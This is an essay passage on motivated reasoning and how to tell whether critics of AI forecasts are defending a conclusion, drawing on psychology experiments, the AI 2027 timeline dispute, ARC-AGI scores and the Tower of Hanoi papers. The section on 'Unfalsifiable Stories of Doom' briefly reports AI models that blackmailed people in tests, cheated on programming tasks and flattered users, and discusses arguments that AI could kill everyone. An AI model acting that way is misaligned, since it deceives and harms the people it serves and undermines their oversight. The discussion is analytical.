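Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people read evidence they dislike. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the experiment in detail and replicate it exactly.

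Each student first saw a card with a study's result, then a fuller description with criticisms of the method. The students rated, from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted each study. In 2014, Guess and Coppock asked 118 people the same questions online.

| Readers | Mean rating of the study that found deterrence | Mean rating of the study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
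| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both years, each side rated the study that agreed with it higher than the one that didn't, and the gaps were similar. The 1979 opponents rated even the study on their side slightly below zero, but they rated the other one much lower.

The students also reported how each study had changed their opinion of the death penalty. After seeing only the result card, both groups reported moving toward the evidence. When the result contradicted their view, supporters moved 0.7 points against the penalty and opponents moved 0.4 points toward it. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported moving toward the penalty after both studies, by 0.8 and 0.7 points, and opponents away from it after both, by 0.9 and 0.8. Kunda takes the first reaction as a sign that people try to be rational,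 since they believe unwelcome evidence until they have some way to refute it. However, the researchers supplied the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have thought of any on their own.

Later work gives good reason to doubt Lord and his colleagues' conclusion that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart. They asked students to report how far their own views had moved, and people may report moving because they feel more certain or want to seem loyal. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the same polarization in reported change on capital punishment, but Guess and Coppock write that no replication has found it by comparing people's opinions before and after seeing the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that people do shift from a moderate to a more extreme position, but not often. Some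 of what looks like polarization comes from people who start out neutral and then take a moderate position.

The original experiment also had no control group, because everyone read both studies. Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment in which they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against the death penalty. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. The biased ratings have been replicated, but the claim that evidence backfires has not. A reader can call a study poor and still move a little toward its conclusion, so a critic who writes a scathing review of an AI forecast may have become slightly less skeptical while reading it.

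Lord and two colleagues later tried to remove the bias in the ratings. According to Kunda, telling people to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. That suggests the students could criticize studies even-handedly but hadn't noticed that they weren't doing so.

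### Explaining the same behavior without a wish

These ratings don't establish that the students' wishes affected their judgment. Lord and his colleagues chose students who already held strong opinions, and a student who thinks that executions deter murder has a reason to find the contrary study less plausible. Kunda concedes this about the capital punishment experiment. Koehler's graduate students showed the same pattern on fictitious issues. Psychologists had raised the objection that prior beliefs could explain the results against nearly all research on motivated reasoning since the 1970s.

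Careful reading of unwelcome evidence is also poor proof that the reader wants it to be false. Nobody has time to check everything, and it makes sense to check surprising claims first. People who check harder find more faults, and the faults are real. Suppose two studies each have four flaws, and a reader finds three in the surprising one and one in the other. She is right about all four, but she would be wrong to conclude that the surprising study is worse without allowing for how much less closely she read the other.

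Two honest people can even move in opposite directions on the same news. Suppose a company delays a new AI model, saying it is too dangerous to release. Lena and Omar both begin with a 20 percent chance that the model is really dangerous. Lena thinks a company would announce such a delay 60 times in 100 if its model were dangerous and 10 times in 100 if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is 6, so her estimate rises to 60 percent. Omar thinks a company with a dangerous model would usually release it for the money and delay only 10 times in 100, while a company with a disappointing model would use danger as an excuse 30 times in 100. His ratio is one third, so his estimate falls to just under 8 percent. Their estimates diverge because they disagree about how companies behave, not because either wanted a particular answer. One of them is presumably wrong about that behavior, which they could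 investigate separately.

Experimenters can't randomly assign lifelong political opinions. People with different politics also grow up with different facts, sources and friends, so any difference in how they read a report has several possible causes. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, cites Tappin, Pennycook and Rand among the researchers who argue that motivation matters far less than more ordinary causes, such as lazy thinking or a general tendency to change one's mind too little. Simpler experiments have had mixed results. Thaler lists eight in which researchers gave people good or bad news of limited reliability. People updated more on the good news in three of them, but not in the other five.

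Some older experiments better isolate the effect of wanting something to be true. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious.

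In other experiments, people who freely agree to argue for something they oppose end up opposing it less. The usual explanation is that they feel foolish and soften their opinion to relieve the feeling. Three psychologists found that people's opinions didn't soften if a tranquilizer had first suppressed their physical agitation. This result is hard to explain if people are only drawing inferences from their prior beliefs.

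Kunda accepted that the boundary between wishes and expectations was blurred. In one of her studies, readers criticized the implausible claim that caffeine might be good for health about as thoroughly as they did claims that threatened them. She suggested that wishes and expectations might work through the same process, and that long-held beliefs might be unpleasant to give up whatever they are about. If so, an observer often can't tell whether someone who criticizes a report in detail wanted it to be wrong or merely expected it to be.

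### Thaler's uninformative messages

Thaler's solution was to send people messages that an honest reasoner could learn nothing from. He first asked people a factual question with a numerical answer, such as the murder and manslaughter rate in the United States in 2016, and told them what it had been in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They had to give their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and they had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. Better answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

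Someone who has just put the chance of a higher answer at 50 percent thinks True News would say "higher" half the time. Fake News would also say it half the time, when the answer is really lower. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message should not affect trust in its source. Thaler writes the judgment of a motivated reasoner as a sum:

log odds of True News = starting log odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × pull of the wish

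The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the middle term is 0. The quantity φ measures how susceptible the person is to the wish, and it is 0 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If the person trusts "higher" and "lower" by different amounts, the difference must come from the last term. A general reluctance to update can't explain it, and neither can ordinary confirmation bias, since both messages fit equally well with what the person said a moment earlier.

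Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analyzed the answers of 987 people who passed attention checks. He assumed that Republicans would like to hear that the murder rate rose under Obama and Democrats the opposite, and he made similar assumptions about eight other political topics. People put the chance of True News about 9 percentage points higher when the message suited their party. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. People trusted messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, more than unwelcome political messages and less than welcome ones. The main results held up when he repeated the experiment with new people a year later.

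People trusted messages from Fake News about 6 points more than messages from True News. This can happen when someone's wishes have already pushed his guess too far in one direction. Messages from True News will then contradict his error while messages from Fake News support it, so he will trust Fake News more.

The 9-point difference also violates the rule that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's. Before the message, a partisan says there is a 50 percent chance that the answer lies on his party's side of his guess. Because he then trusts a welcome message more than an unwelcome one, the average chance he gives his own side across the two messages rises to about 54.5 percent. This is equivalent to receiving evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when there was none. One such shift hardly matters, but five would multiply a person's odds by about 2.5, enough to take someone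 like Nora from 2 percent to almost 5, though nobody has shown that the shifts accumulate this way.

The method depends on people reporting their true medians. If a Republican privately thinks the murder rate was probably higher than the number he gave, perhaps because a more moderate number seemed respectable, he should trust the message "higher" more. Thaler checked whether skewed beliefs were producing the result and found that they weren't, and people's middling trust in neutral messages also counts against a general misunderstanding of the task. His experiment is the best evidence here that wishes bias political judgment even when prior beliefs can't be the reason. It is also evidence that the effect is moderate, since a typical partisan leaned toward his party but was far from believing whatever it wanted.

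### Whether skill protects against bias

People who forecast AI for a living are better at statistics than most of Thaler's subjects. That skill could help them catch their own mistakes, but it could also help them build a better case for the conclusions they want. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people assess risk, argued that wishes influence slow, systematic thought as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to this.

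Kahan and several colleagues became known for a stronger claim, which they called motivated numeracy. They asked people to interpret a table of numbers and reported that, on a politically charged subject, those who were best with numbers were the most divided along party lines. Apparently these people used their skill when the obvious reading was unwelcome and accepted that reading when it suited them. The idea spread widely, perhaps because people like to hear that their clever opponents are the most deluded. Later attempts to replicate the effect have failed, so a critic's mathematical ability is no reason to suspect him of more bias than anyone else.

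There isn't much evidence that ability protects people from motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge found the most one-sided thinking among their most knowledgeable subjects, though these people also had strong opinions. Thaler found almost no differences between demographic groups once he took party preference into account. Scientific training didn't protect Koehler's subjects either.

Making people try harder has mixed results. According to Kunda, people who expect to justify their judgments think more carefully and avoid several common errors, but not all of them. She suspected that someone who wants both to be right and to reach a particular answer may use the extra effort to justify that answer. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this. The question matters here because a forecaster or critic who expects hostile readers is in that situation.

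### German attitudes and an AI test with a right answer

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same kind of number puzzle to study opinions about AI. They asked German adults to read the results of invented evaluations. In one, people who had applied for a parking permit said whether they were satisfied with how the city had handled the application:

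| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants, but only because they handled more applications. The right comparison is between the proportions of applicants who were satisfied, which were 83 percent for the AI and 78 percent for the clerks. Other respondents saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the numbers for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", with no mention of AI. The permit study had 1,692 respondents. In a second study, with 2,464 respondents, Hemesath and Tepe used similar tables for the safety of self-driving cars and for predictions of whether prisoners would commit new crimes after early release.

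The researchers measured people's general attitudes toward AI, such as excitement about its uses or a feeling that it is sinister, before showing them any tables. In the control group, these attitudes didn't affect how well people read the permit table. When the table had the AI label, people whose attitudes strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than similar people in the control group, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Results for self-driving cars were similar. For the prison forecasts, people did worse when the numbers were unwelcome but not noticeably better when they were welcome.

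Opinions about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had little reliable effect except on the prison forecasts. There, people whose view of regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to choose it. The researchers had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers weren't consistent enough with one another, so they used a single question. A weak measure could miss a real effect, so this finding is less certain than the one about general attitudes.

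Many people found the puzzle hard. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, and respondents chose correctly 52 percent of the time for parking permits, 66 percent for cars and 61 percent for prison forecasts. Someone who can't work out which row is better may fall back on what he already thinks of AI. That would bias his reading of the table, but he need not want a particular answer. The study has the same problem as the capital punishment experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the tables but could not assign the attitudes. A person who distrusts AI may hope to see it fail or may just expect it to.

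Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge part of this problem. A prior belief can't change which of two percentages is larger, so anyone who treats the question as arithmetic should answer correctly. But the researchers asked, "Based on this information, who do you think performs better?", and some respondents may have taken that as a question about actual performance. If they didn't trust the evaluation, they could reasonably give it little weight. The researchers suggest varying the supposed source of the numbers, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. If the effect shrank when the source was trustworthy, distrust would be part of the explanation.

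The study surveyed the general public and provides little evidence about experts. Better-educated respondents chose the correct answer more often, but their attitudes swayed them about as much as other people's did. The researchers warn, however, that the samples were too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. A professional forecaster or a computer scientist would work out the two percentages in seconds. If such people are biased about AI, the bias probably shows up in tasks without a known correct answer, such as choosing which past technology to compare AI with or deciding how much weight to give a surprising benchmark result. The German respondents also judged a system's performance in a finished test, while the main dispute among experts is about systems that nobody has built yet.

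## Signs that a critic is defending a conclusion, and how much each one proves

An observer who can't tell what a critic wants can still look at how he argues. Some habits look suspicious, such as switching to a new objection as soon as someone answers the old one. The strength of each habit as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common it is among motivated critics than among everyone else, including honest people with strong priors.

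Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a critic is motivated, or odds of 3 to 7. A sign that is twice as common among motivated critics as among others raises the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46 percent. A second sign of the same strength, independent of the first, raises them to 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. A sign that is equally common in both groups leaves the figure at 30 percent. Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw is probably about equally common in both, because honest people with strong priors do it too.

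The absence of a sign is also evidence. If 40 percent of motivated critics show a habit and 20 percent of other critics do, then a 30 percent probability that a critic is motivated falls to about 24 percent when the critic has had every chance to show the habit and hasn't.

People who search an opponent's work for signs of motivated criticism easily overestimate what a sign proves. Suppose a motivated critic shows some habit in one blog post out of ten, and an honest critic in one out of twenty. Finding the habit in a single random post has a likelihood ratio of 2. But someone who reads 40 posts will find at least one example 99 percent of the time if the critic is motivated and 87 percent of the time if the critic is honest. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so finding an example should raise a reader's belief that the critic is motivated from 30 percent to only about 33 percent.

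Confirmation bias produces most of these habits even in critics who don't want a particular answer, so the signs are only somewhat more common in critics who do. They are better evidence that a critic is biased than that he wants a particular answer. Nobody has measured how much more common they are in arguments about AI, so any figure is a rough guess.

### Heraclitus's ox and a physicist's standards

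An isolated demand for rigor is a standard of proof, perhaps even a good one, that a person applies to an opponent's claim but not to comparable claims of his own. Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) opens with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus taught that nobody can step in the same river twice. But if someone had claimed his ox on the grounds that it had changed since he bought it and was no longer the same animal, Heraclitus would soon have adopted a looser idea of sameness for oxen.

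A dispute of this kind grew up around AI 2027. The scenario came with a model of when a company would build a superhuman coder, a system that can do any programming job as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model's equations and code. It starts from METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling. In one version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

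4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the AI can do tasks of infinite length. As titotal pointed out, that date doesn't depend on the starting point, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would get there just as soon. He also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached only tasks of a few months. He concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model.

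In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the substance of titotal's critique and accepted several of its points, but complained that titotal was largely holding the forecast to the standards of a physics model. He said most other claims about the future of AI would fail much faster by those standards. He also disliked the word "bad" in the critique's title, which he thought served to lower the forecast's status. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post then accused him of making an isolated demand for rigor himself. The commenter said AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a media campaign to raise the status of its own views, and was about 95 percent sure that Mowshowitz had never seriously objected to that. Someone who had helped with AI 2027, and admitted to being biased, replied that its authors had gathered comments from dozens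 if not hundreds of people before publishing. The commenter answered that titotal had consulted the authors too.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some of the errors, and its authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing everything the two had found, plus a few problems the authors noticed themselves, moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Only nine months of the shift came directly from a mistake titotal had pointed out. The authors still rejected the description of their model as "bad". People have to make decisions that depend on when AI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and the authors thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone.

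In drawing his curves, titotal mostly did not apply an unequal standard. He drew six through the same data, including one on which progress soon stops, and endorsed none. But he also wrote, without offering a model, that he was confident a "software-only singularity" (a runaway loop driven by better software without more hardware) would not work. *The practical value of flawed models*, an otherwise admiring response, also describes him as much surer of his philosophical conclusions than of his technical ones. He may have good grounds, and ruling something out takes less precision than dating it. Still, anyone who asks for strong theory or tested data before believing a forecast should be able to say which of the two supports his own.

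His critique also gives an example from the forecasters' side. A graph on the AI 2027 website left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When titotal asked why, the forecasters said that the tasks those models could do were too short to be meaningful. GPT-3's tasks were about two seconds long, but the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose tasks were about eight seconds long. The curve fitted worse with the two missing models included.

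A critic may apply unequal standards innocently, because he lacks the time to examine every claim closely. For example, titotal wrote that he had been content to ignore AI 2027 until a video about it drew millions of views. To check whether a critic is also defending a conclusion, an observer can ask him to name a comparable claim he accepts and apply the same test to it. If that claim fails, an honest critic will trust it less or relax the standard. If he says the two cases differ, he should be able to explain how without mentioning which conclusion each one supports.

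### Objections that no one really held

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a short essay in 2008 called *Is That Your True Rejection?* People who heard his views on superintelligence often told him that they had no reason to listen to a man without a PhD, and some advised him to come back with one. He doubted that a PhD would help, because he suspected that people rejected his ideas for sounding like science fiction or the creed of a doomsday cult. If he got one, he expected to hear that plenty of people have doctorates and that he should come back with tenure.

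A person's true objection is the actual reason they hold their view, so answering it would change the view. If a critic gives some other reason, an opponent can waste years answering it. For example, anyone whose true objection was about credentials should have become at least a little more worried when Hinton, who has a doctorate and a Nobel Prize, later spoke up.

A critic who answers each rebuttal with a new objection may honestly have held several from the start. Suppose Nora, at 2 percent, has five independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves her odds. If a colleague refutes one, she should double her odds, to about 4 percent, and can properly raise the next. If the colleague refutes all five, she should be at about 40 percent. It is suspicious if her estimate doesn't change as her reasons are refuted. Yudkowsky also allows in his essay that people may be unable to put their true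 objection into words, because it can be an intuition or a habit of thought that a profession has good reason to teach.

Forecasters can also publish reasons that their views don't depend on. Someone involved in AI 2027 wrote on LessWrong that its timeline model had hardly influenced anyone's beliefs and was closer to a check that the story wasn't crazy. Many readers had assumed that the model produced the date. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the comment understated the model's role, and explained the history in the comments on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The team first put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2027 because that was his median, which he had based on arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks and on a very crude early version of the model. Later modeling and new evidence pushed his median to 2028, but the team kept the story's date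 because rewriting it would have taken a long time and changed little. He said that they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

A critic who discredited the model had therefore attacked only part of the support for the forecast. The forecasters may have claimed other support because it made the forecast harder to refute, or they may have had many reasons for their belief, as people usually do, and published the ones they could quantify. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo's later behavior favors the second explanation. They first wrote that the critique did not significantly move their overall median, then crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly would.

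A critic's true objection can be tested by asking, before answering it, "If I could show you that this is wrong, what would your probability be?" If the critic says "about the same", answering the objection would do little to change their estimate. A critic who says "much higher" but doesn't budge after hearing the answer has given an observer better evidence than a hunch that they are defending a conclusion.

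### Three versions of ARC-AGI

People move the goalposts when they say a certain achievement would count as real intelligence, or as proof of danger, and then ask for a harder one once it happens. Someone who fixes a bad test also replaces it with a harder one, so moving the goalposts and fixing a test can look identical.

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but for years language models solved almost none. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within the official cost limit and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, released a harder version in March 2025, on which the leading models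 scored in the low single digits. A third version followed in March 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, as revised in April 2026, gives 0.5 percent as the best score on the third version of the test. In July the foundation reported a score of 30 percent for Claude Opus 5. On September 3 it reported 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent on a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was a general intelligence.

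Chollet's move to new versions of ARC-AGI can look like an endless retreat to someone who had heard that solving the test would be a great step toward general intelligence, but his 2024 report of o3's scores shows two marks of honest repair. He let the old test count for something by calling o3's result a genuine breakthrough, and he announced the next goalpost before anyone reached it. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He also expected o3 to do badly on the second version of the test, which was already in preparation, and it did.

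One weakness of his criterion is that test makers look for tasks that current systems fail, and they will probably find some as long as any exist. A score near zero on the day of release is therefore weak evidence of how long the failure will last. The first version remained difficult for about five years, but scores on the third rose from 0.5 percent in March to 63 percent in September, less than six months later. A skeptic who cited the March score as a sign that AI can't cope with anything new has to count the September score as evidence against his view. If he now says that the games were never a good test, he should explain why he didn't notice that in March.

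People who announce progress can move the goalposts closer. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, so a company that prefers the 99.9 percent score has chosen its standard after the measurement, or at least appears to have. Kokotajlo did not move a goalpost when he changed his median from 2027 to 2028, because he was still predicting the same event and said that the date had changed. He would have moved one if he had kept the date and quietly weakened the definition of a superhuman coder.

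An observer can check what a critic said it would mean for AI to pass a test before any AI had passed it, and how far his estimate moved afterward. Old posts and interviews often contain this information. The statements should all come from the same person, though. Skeptics as a group always seem to be moving the goalposts, because a skeptic whose test AI has passed tends to go quiet and another with a harder test takes his place.

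### Alien drives and human drives

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. Their essay criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences of their own, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. According to the essay, no behavior by today's systems could count against this theory.

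The evidence for that charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad behavior differently. In their online appendix, they list cases of AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users absurdly or praised Hitler, and they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behavior. Millions of people also have friendly conversations with AI every day, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this very weak evidence about what the systems want, because companies train them to sound friendly. The essay's reply is that one could reason the same way about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without a specific reason.

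If misbehavior raises the probability of a theory, the rule about expected evidence requires good behavior to lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a dangerous AI would act friendly in 95 tests out of 100 and a harmless one in 99. Someone who starts at 50 percent confidence that the AI is dangerous should fall to 49 percent after a friendly answer and rise to 83 percent after an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore defend giving the bad cases far more attention, but they can't say that friendliness is no evidence at all. A long run of friendly answers would be strong evidence if each were independent of the rest. The real dispute is whether they are independent. If one round of training taught a model to sound friendly everywhere, even a million polite replies would add little to the evidence from the first.

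The essay has trouble with the same test. It says that every item in the appendix is human rather than alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. But these models learned from human writing, so almost anything they do wrong will resemble something people have done. The essay admits that models behave in alien ways when given deliberately bizarre inputs, but says this shows little about future systems. It never makes clear what a model would have to do to count against the theory of "human drives".

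The lack of a test often has an innocent explanation. Several readers replied to the essay that the dangerous behavior might appear only in systems much more capable than today's, and that a logical argument about a future machine is still an argument. The authors had already conceded part of this, writing that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Many people have also never asked themselves what would change their minds, and cannot answer when someone else asks.

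A better question is what critics would have expected to see by now if they were wrong. Answering it doesn't require predicting the behavior of machines that don't exist. Yudkowsky could be asked what he expected of systems as capable as today's, and Barnett what he would have expected them to do if their drives had been alien. If a critic names something that happened and admits that it counts somewhat against their view, that is good evidence of honesty. It is a bad sign if they would have counted either result in their favor.

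### Eight disks and a short program

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this and other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at around 7 or 8 disks. They also wrote less working on the hardest puzzles than on less difficult ones. Many skeptics took the paper as proof that the models didn't reason at all.

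Two replies appeared within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that several of the same models had no trouble with 15 disks when they could write a short program to print the 32,767 moves instead of listing them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed in the original paper had no solution. Many people who believed in rapid progress thought these replies settled the matter.

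Each side had welcomed its evidence too quickly. Including unsolvable puzzles is a serious fault, and a skeptic would surely have objected to it in a study that favored the models, but the fault concerned the river crossings. On the Tower of Hanoi, *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves needed for 8 disks, long before they ran out of room to write. The successful programs don't explain those early errors. The comment's authors called their tests preliminary, and its first version listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. The human author, Alex Lawsen, later explained that he had written the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

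Neither reading fits the results well. The programs suggest that the models had learned the method, and the illegal moves suggest that they couldn't follow it move by move for very long. Occasional errors would be enough to cause this. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of making 255 moves without a mistake. That is a weakness in a system meant for long tasks, but a much smaller one than being unable to reason.

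Later results weaken the stronger claim. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad the month after the paper came out. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues reported that a team of language-model agents had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a single error. The researchers had told the agents the method, given each one a single move to make, and used voting to catch mistakes. The result supports the view that small slips were the problem, but it provides little evidence about whether one model could have solved the puzzle alone. Anyone impressed by the collapse at 8 disks should be at least somewhat impressed by this result too, while critics who dismissed the collapse as a trick of the format should remember how much help these agents had.

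AI 2027 also included a supporting argument that its authors had accepted too easily. It said that companies now release models sooner after training them, and counted this as evidence that progress is accelerating. titotal showed that this is evidence against acceleration, because if companies held the early models for months before release, progress between models was slower than the release dates suggest. Mowshowitz agreed, and so did the authors, who removed the argument. The mistake could have happened without anyone on the team wanting a particular conclusion, since people check an argument less carefully when it supports what they already expect.

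A strong prior is also the innocent explanation for most cases in which a critic accepts some results more readily than others. To tell bias from a strong prior, an observer can pick a fault that doesn't depend on the conclusion, such as an unsolvable puzzle in a test, and ask the critic whether he would have forgiven it had the result gone the other way. The question may also help him judge more evenly, as it did the students in the capital punishment research.

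### Choosing whom to answer

A person who answers only his weakest opponents can win every argument without learning whether he is right. Skeptics can spend years arguing with people who say that chatbots are already conscious, and forecasters with people who say that chatbots are just autocomplete.

Real cases are rarely so clear, because the two sides disagree about which argument is strongest. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* addresses only Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on the grounds that no text unites everyone who worries about AI and this one comes closest. One reader agreed that the book made its case poorly but complained that the essay ignored a better version. In that version the AI's preferences needn't be alien, since a very powerful system that pursued anything short of what humanity as a whole wants would be a disaster. Another reader replied that this was no longer the book's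 argument, and that a critic may expect authors to put their best case in their book. Both had a point, because the essay damages the book's argument about evolution and strange preferences but doesn't refute people who never relied on that argument.

The AI 2027 team had a similar grievance. One member estimated that the timeline model had taken about 5 percent as much work as the scenario, and wished critics had spent more time on the scenario and on the separate model of what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. A commenter replied that the early dates had made the work famous. By that standard, titotal had criticized an important part of the work, even if it was also the weakest.

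On the other side, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". That is a reasonable reply to someone who would rather not think about dates, but a weaker one to METR's plain exponential trend, which is also a model and has far fewer parts. The response also discusses titotal's stronger proposal to choose plans that hold up whatever the date, so this is at most a mild case of defending a conclusion.

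People often answer a weak argument for ordinary reasons, such as that it has the most readers or that an editor asked them to review it. It helps to ask a critic who makes the best case on the other side, and what is hard to answer in it. A critic who names someone and describes the argument in words that person would accept has at least read the opposition. One who says there are no good opponents may just not have read widely.

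### How the signs rank

The signs differ most in how well an honest person with a strong prior can avoid them. Each ratio in the table is a guess that assumes the sign appears in its clearest form and the observer has already asked the critic about it.

| Sign, in its clearest form | Rough likelihood ratio | A 30 percent suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Says that an answer would change his estimate, gets the answer, and doesn't change it | 4 | 63 percent |
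| Drops his own stated test after someone passes it, and gives the pass no weight | 3 | 56 percent |
| Forgives a fault in welcome evidence that he condemns in unwelcome evidence | 2 | 46 percent |
| Keeps a standard for others after seeing that his own claims fail it | 1.5 | 39 percent |
| Can't name anything that would count against his view | 1.3 | 36 percent |
| Answers only weak opponents | 1.1 | 32 percent |

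The strongest sign is that a critic replaces an objection once it has been answered. He has said in advance how much the objection matters, so a strong prior alone can't explain why his estimate doesn't change. Changing the test after a system passes it is nearly as strong a sign when there is a written record of the original test. It is slightly weaker because tests of AI do turn out to be faulty, often in ways that nobody notices until a system passes them.

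An uneven welcome is common even among people with no preferred conclusion, so it gets a ratio of 2 only when the fault has nothing to do with the conclusion. Unequal standards are weaker evidence still, because an honest critic can usually point to some difference between two claims. AI 2027 and titotal's doubts about it, for example, make different kinds of claims. Failing to name a possible counterexample proves little when the forecast is about machines that nobody has built. Choosing weak opponents also proves little, because the choice depends heavily on who is famous at the time.

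Someone who multiplied all six ratios would become 96 percent sure that a critic was motivated. That is far too confident, because the signs aren't independent. A critic who holds his opponents to a higher standard will almost inevitably judge their studies more harshly too, so seeing both signs is only slightly stronger evidence than seeing one.

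## A worked example: Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker on superintelligence

Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on isolated demands for rigor, has been arguing about AI with Steven Pinker since 2022. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language and human progress. Both admire careful reasoning, and each thinks the other's side has fallen short of it, so their dispute is a good case on which to try the signs.

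### From GPT-2 to a challenge on X

Pinker was already skeptical of AI doomsdays in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander dates his doubts about further progress to 2019, when the language model GPT-2 was new. In June 2022 both men took part in a long argument over GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and whether "scaling" (building larger models of the same kind) would eventually produce a system that could do all the intellectual work people do. Introducing part of the argument in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

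Pinker became harsher in 2023. In the passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted that March, he described fears of AI catastrophe as cut off from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and every other source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He added that the people who held these fears had a bad habit in common with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and that many of the same people belonged to both groups.

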